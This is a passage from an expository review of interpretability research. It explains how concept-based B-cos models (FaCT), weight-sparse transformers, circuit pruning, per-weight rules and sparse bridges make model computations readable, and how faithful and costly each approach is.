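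With SAEs at two layers, the same algebra expresses a late concept as a sum of earlier ones. For a picture of a school bus, an early concept for yellow accounted for 4.3% of the "school bus" score, and an early concept for curves accounted for 2.9% of a later "wheel" concept.

### Where the reconstruction error goes

FaCT's SAE does not reconstruct the activations perfectly. Suppose the activation is $(4,3)$ and the rest of the network is the single B-cos unit from the first example, so the original score is 4.608. If the SAE finds only one concept, with direction $(1,0)$ and amount 4, its reconstruction is $(4,0)$, and the unit returns 1.44.

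A post-hoc explanation that left out the missing part would give a score of 1.44, while the network's score is 4.608. Keeping that part as a remainder would make the explanation exact, but it would attribute 2.304 to the concept and 2.304 to the unnamed remainder. In FaCT, the model's score is 1.44, and all of it comes from the concept.

The explanation is therefore lossless for the new model, but not for the original network. The reconstruction error is now a permanent part of the model and can change its predictions, and so its accuracy, just as splicing an ordinary SAE into a network can. Anyone who used FaCT to explain the decisions of the B-cos network it came from would be using a surrogate, with the same kind of output loss as any other surrogate.

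As with CBM-zero, the contributions would still add up exactly if the SAE's weights were random, so the model's value depends on how accurate it remains and whether people can understand its concepts.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tested FaCT on ImageNet with three of the architectures in the table: ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and the small vision transformer with convolutional first layers. Without an SAE, the B-cos versions are between 73.6% and 79.5% accurate, depending on the architecture and training. Adding an SAE at an early, middle or late layer lowered accuracy by less than 3%. On photographs of 200 bird species, it lowered accuracy by less than 1%. As with FLINT, the models with and without an SAE can have similar accuracy and still classify individual images differently.

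Accuracy rose when more concepts were active per image, and SAEs at earlier layers needed more active concepts to reach the same accuracy. A user who wants a short explanation must therefore accept a less accurate model or look only at the largest contributions. The SAE adds little computation. DenseNet-121 took 104 seconds to process 50,000 images without it and 108 to 112 seconds with it.

### Whether the concepts are consistent and readable

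A concept is easier to understand if it responds to the same kind of thing in different images. To measure this consistency without hand-labelled parts, the researchers used DINOv2, a separate vision network trained on unlabelled images. For each image, they averaged DINOv2's features over the pixels that contributed to a concept. They compared these averages across images using cosine similarity and subtracted the similarity obtained with random pixel maps.

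The subtraction matters when comparing FaCT with methods such as CRAFT, which find separate concepts for each class. Random maps scored almost 0 across all of ImageNet but about 0.40 within a single class, because pictures of the same class resemble each other.

In the last block of ResNet-50, the average consistency was 0.37 for FaCT's concepts and 0.09 for the B-cos network's individual channels. In the third of four blocks of DenseNet-121, the figures were 0.39 and 0.11. FaCT's concepts were also more consistent than CRAFT's. This measure relies on DINOv2 to determine similarity, but it agreed reasonably well with people in a user study. Its ranking of concepts correlated positively with the ratings of all 38 participants, and strongly with those of 20.

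In that study, volunteers saw the ten images that most activated each concept and rated how interpretable the concept was from 1 to 5. They rated FaCT's concepts much higher than B-cos channels. Each concept appeared both with and without maps of the contributing pixels. The maps raised ratings most for early-layer concepts, by about half a point on average.

Some concepts gained much more. In slides for a talk, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues show the four early concepts that gained most, including one for upward curves, which rose from 1.8 to 4.3, and one for backgrounds, which rose from 2.0 to 5.0. Without the maps, people could not tell which part of the picture the concept responded to. The study measured whether people could see a pattern, which is easier than predicting what the model will do.

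### Testing the contributions

In deletion tests on 400 images, ranking concepts by their exact contributions produced steeper falls in the class score and the accuracy than ranking the same concepts by gradients or by CRAFT's Sobol indices. The comparison somewhat disadvantaged Sobol indices, which need many random trials. The tests used only 4 sets of trials instead of CRAFT's 32 because, with thousands of concepts, even 4 sets took over 32,000 runs of the network per image.

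At early layers, deleting a few concepts made accuracy collapse. These concepts were active in every image, and Parchami-Araghi and colleagues suspect that they represent the average activation. If so, the SAE had recreated the bias its designers removed, as concepts that aren't specific to any image. When the researchers exempted these concepts from deletion, accuracy no longer collapsed, but the exact contributions still gave the best ranking.

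As with gradient times input, a concept's exact contribution is not the same as how much the score falls when the concept is deleted. Suppose the SAE in the toy example had found both entries of $(4,3)$ as separate concepts. Each would contribute 2.304 to the score of 4.608. Deleting the second concept leaves $(4,0)$ and lowers the score by 3.168, to 1.44. The score falls by more than 2.304 because the cosine drops from 0.96 to 0.6, which also shrinks the first concept's contribution.

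### What the sums leave unexplained

The toy example also shows that the sums don't explain why the matrix has the values it does for this input. Those values come from the cosines in every later layer, which depend on all the active concepts together. A concept can therefore affect a score by changing how much the other concepts count, and no term in the sum records this separately. In a vision transformer, the matrix also includes the attention patterns, which the sums take as given, as attribution graphs do.

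SAEs trained on the same layer can also learn different concepts. On one layer of DenseNet-121, SAEs with different numbers of active concepts had stability scores of about 0.70 to 0.76, where 1 means matching dictionaries. Two FaCT models built from the same network could therefore explain the same picture differently, even though each explanation is exact for its own model.

The mathematics also doesn't determine what a concept means. In one example, FaCT classified a picture of basketball as volleyball, scoring volleyball 3.7 and basketball 3.0. Four concepts contributed to both scores, and the researchers interpreted them as a ball, jerseys, a person in a sports shirt, and limbs. This makes the mistake easier to understand than a map of important pixels does. But an automatic naming method called the sports shirt concept "rugby" and the limbs concept "flexible", even though the researchers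 picked the best of its top three suggestions for each concept.

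## Transformers trained with few nonzero weights

In a B-cos network, the matrix that turns an image into class scores is different for every image. A network's weights are the same for every input, so anyone who could read them directly would have a single explanation of everything the network does. In an ordinary language model nobody can, because each neuron connects to thousands of others. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, therefore trained transformers at OpenAI in which nearly all the weights are zero. (Leo Gao had earlier led the work on sparse autoencoders for GPT-4.)

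### Setting weights to zero during training

The models resemble GPT-2 and learned to predict the next token of Python code. After each training step, the program keeps a limited number of weights in each matrix, those with the largest absolute values, and sets the rest to zero. For example, if a matrix contains 0.9, −0.05, 0.3 and 0.02 and the limit is two weights, the program keeps 0.9 and 0.3. A zeroed weight can become nonzero again, because training still computes an update for it. The limit starts high enough to keep every weight and falls over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end.

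Training a transformer with few nonzero weights discourages superposition, because a concept spread over many units needs many weights to read and write it. A sparse autoencoder limits how many features are active at once, but not how many other features each one connects to. Gao's post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* points out that setting most weights to zero guarantees few connections between features if the features are the model's own units.

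The nonzero weights then form the edges of a graph. Its nodes are neurons, attention channels, and "residual channels" (the places where a layer reads or writes one entry of the residual stream). A neuron that reads one residual channel and writes to another makes a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

### Pruning to one task

The whole graph is still far too large to read, so Gao and colleagues looked for the part that performs a given task. They wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. In one task, the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it.

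For each task, an algorithm learns one number per node and keeps the node if that number is positive. The algorithm minimises the cross-entropy on the task plus a penalty for each node kept. It applies mean ablation to the other nodes, freezing each at its average activation over the training data. A neuron with an average of 0.2 outputs 0.2 at every token, so it no longer carries information about the input.

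Pruning produces the smallest circuit the algorithm can find that reaches a target loss, usually 0.15. At that loss, the geometric average of the probabilities the circuit gives to the correct token is about 86%. Pruned models are often badly calibrated, so the researchers also fit a scale and a shift to the final scores, though they say it is unclear whether this is principled.

### Reading two circuits

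The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects quotes, with a positive value for both kinds of opening quote. Another records the quote type, with a positive value for a double quote and a negative value for a single one. In layer 10, the quote detector determines where an attention head attends, and the type neuron determines what the head copies. The end of the string therefore receives a positive number after a double quote and a negative number after a single one, and this number determines the closing quote.

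A second task is to close a list with one bracket if it is flat and two if it is nested. An attention channel detects opening brackets, and its head averages the detector's value over all preceding tokens to measure nesting depth. A later head promotes the double bracket only if this average exceeds a threshold.

This mechanism can fail because the average depends on the number of tokens as well as the number of opening brackets. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A flat list with one opening bracket in ten tokens has an average of 0.1, and a nested list with two has 0.2, so the model closes both correctly. If the nested list grows to 20 tokens without more opening brackets, its average falls to 0.1 and the model closes it with a single bracket. An unmatched opening bracket in a comment before the flat list can cause the opposite error. If the comment adds only that one token, the average rises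 to about 0.18 and the model closes the flat list with two brackets.

Gao and colleagues tried both kinds of input on the unpruned model, and it made the predicted mistakes. Long lists also caused mistakes in dense models of similar ability. The explanation predicted errors on kinds of input that the pruning algorithm had not used, which is good evidence for it.

The researchers interpreted circuits for three tasks, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. Their diagram of the bracket circuit has 7 nodes and 4 edges, but omits 11 attention channels and 48 neurons. They replaced some apparently redundant parts by rescaling two activations, and they warn that rescaling can hide superposition. They only partly explain the circuit for the third task, remembering whether a variable holds a set or a string.

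### How much smaller the circuits are

Across the 20 tasks, circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as equally accurate circuits in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. The circuits were sufficient, since they performed the tasks with every other node frozen, and necessary, since freezing only the circuit's nodes severely damaged performance.

Counting edges can make a sparse network look simpler than it is, because all its parts have fewer edges. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, removed 70% or 90% of the weights from a trained image classifier, then retrained the rest. The circuits for recognising individual classes then had about a third and a ninth as many weights as before, respectively. But they contained slightly more nodes. The circuits originally contained 15.0% of all nodes on average, and this share rose by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points.

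Training with few nonzero weights from the start may work better than removing weights after training. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the main comparison on language models trained on simple English stories, but counted nodes instead of edges. The sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on two of three tasks. On the third, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

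### An exact network and an approximate circuit

The full sparse model is its own explanation by construction, because anyone can recompute its exact output for every input from its graph of nodes, edges and the fixed operations between them. The graph includes one dense part with a simple meaning, a 2,048 by 2,048 table of scores for how often one token follows another. But nobody has interpreted a whole graph, and OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) reports that large parts of the models' computation remain uninterpreted.

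A pruned circuit is small enough to read, but it only approximates the full model. The four components at the centre of the quote circuit have 41 edges in the full model, and the circuit uses only 9 of them. Freezing the other nodes changes the output. The circuit may also use a different mechanism from the full model, because the pruning objective rewards any set of nodes that performs the task.

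Drori found several examples of this mismatch. The most striking used a nonsense task, in which the token after a short phrase about a person should be "is" for a male name and "when" for a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was over 95% accurate. It should not have found an accurate circuit for this task, because the model had no reason to learn it. The ordinary version of the task, where the correct token is "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes.

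In one circuit for the ordinary task, an attention head attended equally to every token, whereas in the original model it attended mainly to the name. The circuit still worked because the values the head copied were close to zero except at names. In another circuit, a node that was positive for male names in the original model was instead negative for female names.

Drori also pruned a model on sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". The two people had different genders in every sentence used for pruning, so a circuit could succeed by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. The original model was right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, so it cannot have relied on the second rule. Yet many of the 77 successful pruning runs, which differed only in their random starting points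 and data order, produced circuits that failed almost completely on same-gender sentences.

Part of the problem may be normalisation, which divides activations by their overall size. Pruning makes activations smaller, so normalisation magnifies the few nodes that remain. When Drori fixed the divisors at their original values, the circuits became much larger, and they generalised better in a large model but worse in a small one. Zhang used a similar restriction and found that without it, heavily pruned models seemed to have smaller circuits than they really did.

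These results are stronger evidence against the pruning than against the sparse training, as Drori also concludes. The experiments also set removed nodes to zero instead of their average values, because zeroing gave smaller circuits. Mean ablation might have been more faithful, but circuits found that way needed about 100 nodes just to choose between "he" and "she". One reader who works on parameter decomposition suggested adapting its approach by removing random or deliberately damaging subsets of the unused nodes, instead of all of them at once.

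Gao and colleagues had acknowledged that their circuits were not fully faithful. A stricter test replaces each supposedly irrelevant node with its value on other text, and in early experiments it was much harder to pass than mean ablation. They argue that unnatural activations should usually make a circuit perform worse, so mean ablation is unlikely to make a model look more interpretable than it is. Drori's nonsense task is a counterexample for zero ablation, but it isn't clear how often mean ablation would fail in the same way.

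Whether two models seem to share a circuit depends on how researchers compare them. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers with about 416 million weights, up to 90% of them zero, to choose the next step of simple logical proofs. They compared circuits from a dense model and one with 75% zeros. The circuits shared few connections, sometimes hardly more than expected by chance. The lists of the ten most important attention heads overlapped much more, but much of that overlap came from a fixed rule for breaking ties between heads with equal scores, and it disappeared when ties were broken at random.

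The circuits still identified nodes that the model uses for multi-step proofs. In a sparse model, some nodes appeared in circuits for multi-step proofs but not in circuits for the single steps. Disabling these nodes lowered accuracy on multi-step proofs but left accuracy on the single steps largely unchanged.

### Describing individual weights

Describing each weight without first choosing a task is a more direct way to read the full graph. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, July 2026) tested whether a short rule can predict when a weight matters. It sampled nonzero MLP weights from four models: one of Gao and colleagues' Python models, a sparse and a dense model with the same architecture from Drori's work, and Pythia-70M, an ordinary dense language model.

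The researchers set each weight to zero in turn and recorded the passages where the model's predictions changed most. Gemini 3 Flash, a language model, read those passages and wrote 100 candidate rules as short Python functions. For example, one rule is true when the current token is "import" or "from".

To test a rule, the researchers set the weight to zero except where the rule is true. If $\mathrm{CE}_0$ is the original cross-entropy, $\mathrm{CE}_\varnothing$ the cross-entropy with the weight at zero everywhere, and $\mathrm{CE}_f$ the cross-entropy with the weight restored where the rule $f$ holds, then

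$$\text{recovery}=1-\frac{\mathrm{CE}_f-\mathrm{CE}_0}{\mathrm{CE}_\varnothing-\mathrm{CE}_0}$$

Suppose zeroing a weight raises the loss by 0.0004 nats, and restoring it only where the rule is true leaves a rise of 0.00004, so the recovery is 0.9. The researchers also calculate the inverse, which is the same quantity with the weight restored only where the rule is false. A rule passes if its recovery is at least 0.75, its inverse is at most 0.25, and it is true for no more than half of all tokens. Without the last condition, a rule that is always true would pass. A random rule that meets this condition has a recovery of at most about 0.5.

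Each weight had so many candidate rules that some could pass by luck, so the researchers tested the best one on new text. The strictest measure in the table counts a weight only if its average score over ten further samples is reliably high enough.

| Model | Passed on the text used to write the rule | Passed on new text | Passed reliably on ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
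| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

In the sparse models, 20% to 30% of the weights with a large effect on the loss had a rule that passed on new text, compared with 0% to 3% in the dense models. The dense models had very few such weights, and the Pythia sample had none, which makes this comparison less certain. Drori's two models give the clearest comparison overall because they share an architecture and training data. The choice of language model changed the pass rates by up to 30 percentage points but did not change the ranking of the four models.

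The rules can be more specific than a description of a neuron. One neuron in the Python model responds to numbers, and its nine input weights include separate ones for numbers with one, two and three digits. But the rules describe when a weight matters without explaining what it does, and they can refer only to nearby tokens. For one weight involved in closing strings, the best rule that used only the current token scored −0.98, while a rule that also used up to eight previous tokens scored 0.83. A richer set of rules might explain more weights. About 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model currently have no reliable rule.

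Limiting the number of active neurons instead of the number of weights can also make the parts of a model easier to describe. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories with 8,192 neurons in each MLP, only eight of which can be active for each token. A language model used descriptions of the neurons to predict when they would be active, and was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. In 14 of 15 further examples, 50 neurons or fewer were enough to give the predicted token at least 95% of its original probability, with a median of 12. Each of these sets of neurons explains the prediction for a single prompt.

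Because the model's true units are known, Korznikov and colleagues could also check whether a transcoder recovers them. A transcoder with the same number of features reconstructed the output of one MLP with only 1% normalised error, but it did not recover the directions the model was using. The average cosine similarity between each neuron's output direction and the closest transcoder feature was only 0.71. For a sparse autoencoder, it was 0.47.

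### What sparse training costs

For a model with a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights makes the circuits smaller and the predictions better, because there are more possible positions for each nonzero weight and each neuron has fewer connections. Training on more data improves predictions but generally makes the circuits larger.

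Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute, for both training and use, as a dense model of comparable ability. One reason is that scattered nonzero weights don't fit into the dense blocks of numbers that some units of an H100 chip are built to process. Those units do about 16 times as much arithmetic per second as the chip's other units. Another reason is that training computes updates even for the weights that are zero. The researchers think better software would help, but they do not expect sparse models ever to be as efficient as dense ones.

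They also struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, still describes this as a challenge. Sheng and Fu's model with 75% zeros has about 100 million nonzero weights, but it learned only a narrow family of proofs, so it does not show that a general language model with that many nonzero weights would be interpretable.

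### Bridges to existing models

One way around the cost is to use a sparse model to explain a dense model that already exists. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside "bridges", which translate between the two models' activations before every attention and MLP step. At step $i$, an encoder $f_i$ turns the dense activation $h_i^d$ into the sparse activation $h_i^s$, and a decoder $g_i$ translates back. Part of the training loss is the normalised squared error in both directions:

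$$\sum_i \mathrm{NMSE}\big(f_i(h_i^d),h_i^s\big)+\mathrm{NMSE}\big(g_i(h_i^s),h_i^d\big)$$

Another part of the training loss compares outputs. The researchers run one model up to some step, translate its activation and run the other model from there. They penalise the KL divergence of the resulting prediction from the dense model's own. A four-layer model has eight steps, so using either model at each step would give 256 combinations, but the training covers only those that switch models once.

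Bridges bring back the losses that a sparse model avoids when used alone, because they make it a surrogate for the dense model. The translated activations have reconstruction loss, and the combined runs have output loss. The two models may also use different mechanisms.

The researchers tested the bridges by changing one node in the sparse model and translating the change into the dense model. When they changed the node for quote type from double to single, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar change made the dense model more likely to put a colon after "return True", as it would after "while True", but the effect was weaker. These preliminary tests show that the two models share some usable information about quotes and colons, but they don't establish that the models' circuits match.

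Other researchers start from the dense model's weights. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) approximate each weight matrix by the product of two matrices with many zeros. They replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small, leaving 26.8 million nonzero weights. The loss was 3.90 and fell to 3.44 after further training on 21 million tokens. A sparse model of the same size that they trained from scratch needed 2.9 billion tokens to reach 3.45.

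The circuits in the two models were similar in size on two tasks. On two others, removing the circuit from the model trained from scratch barely hurt or improved performance, so the circuit was not necessary. This is a limited test of Gao and colleagues' approach, because Yan and colleagues turned off the limit on active units and chose nodes by estimated importance instead of learning which to keep.

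Exact factorisations of one GPT-2 matrix reproduce it without error, but they were harder to read than the approximate version. They needed more edges to preserve the same behaviour, because their factors contain no zeros.

Further training can also simplify a dense model without setting its weights to zero. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* reports that models with up to 7 billion parameters can keep their original loss with about 0.4% of their attention connections between tokens. After this training, circuits for specific tasks had up to 100 times fewer edges.

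*Circuit Condensation* (2026) trains a model to concentrate one behaviour in a smaller circuit. A circuit with 13 edges has 8,192 possible subsets of edges, few enough for researchers to test them all, which is impossible with 400 edges. But the smaller circuit belongs to the retrained model, whose predictions had a median KL divergence of 0.215 from the original model's.
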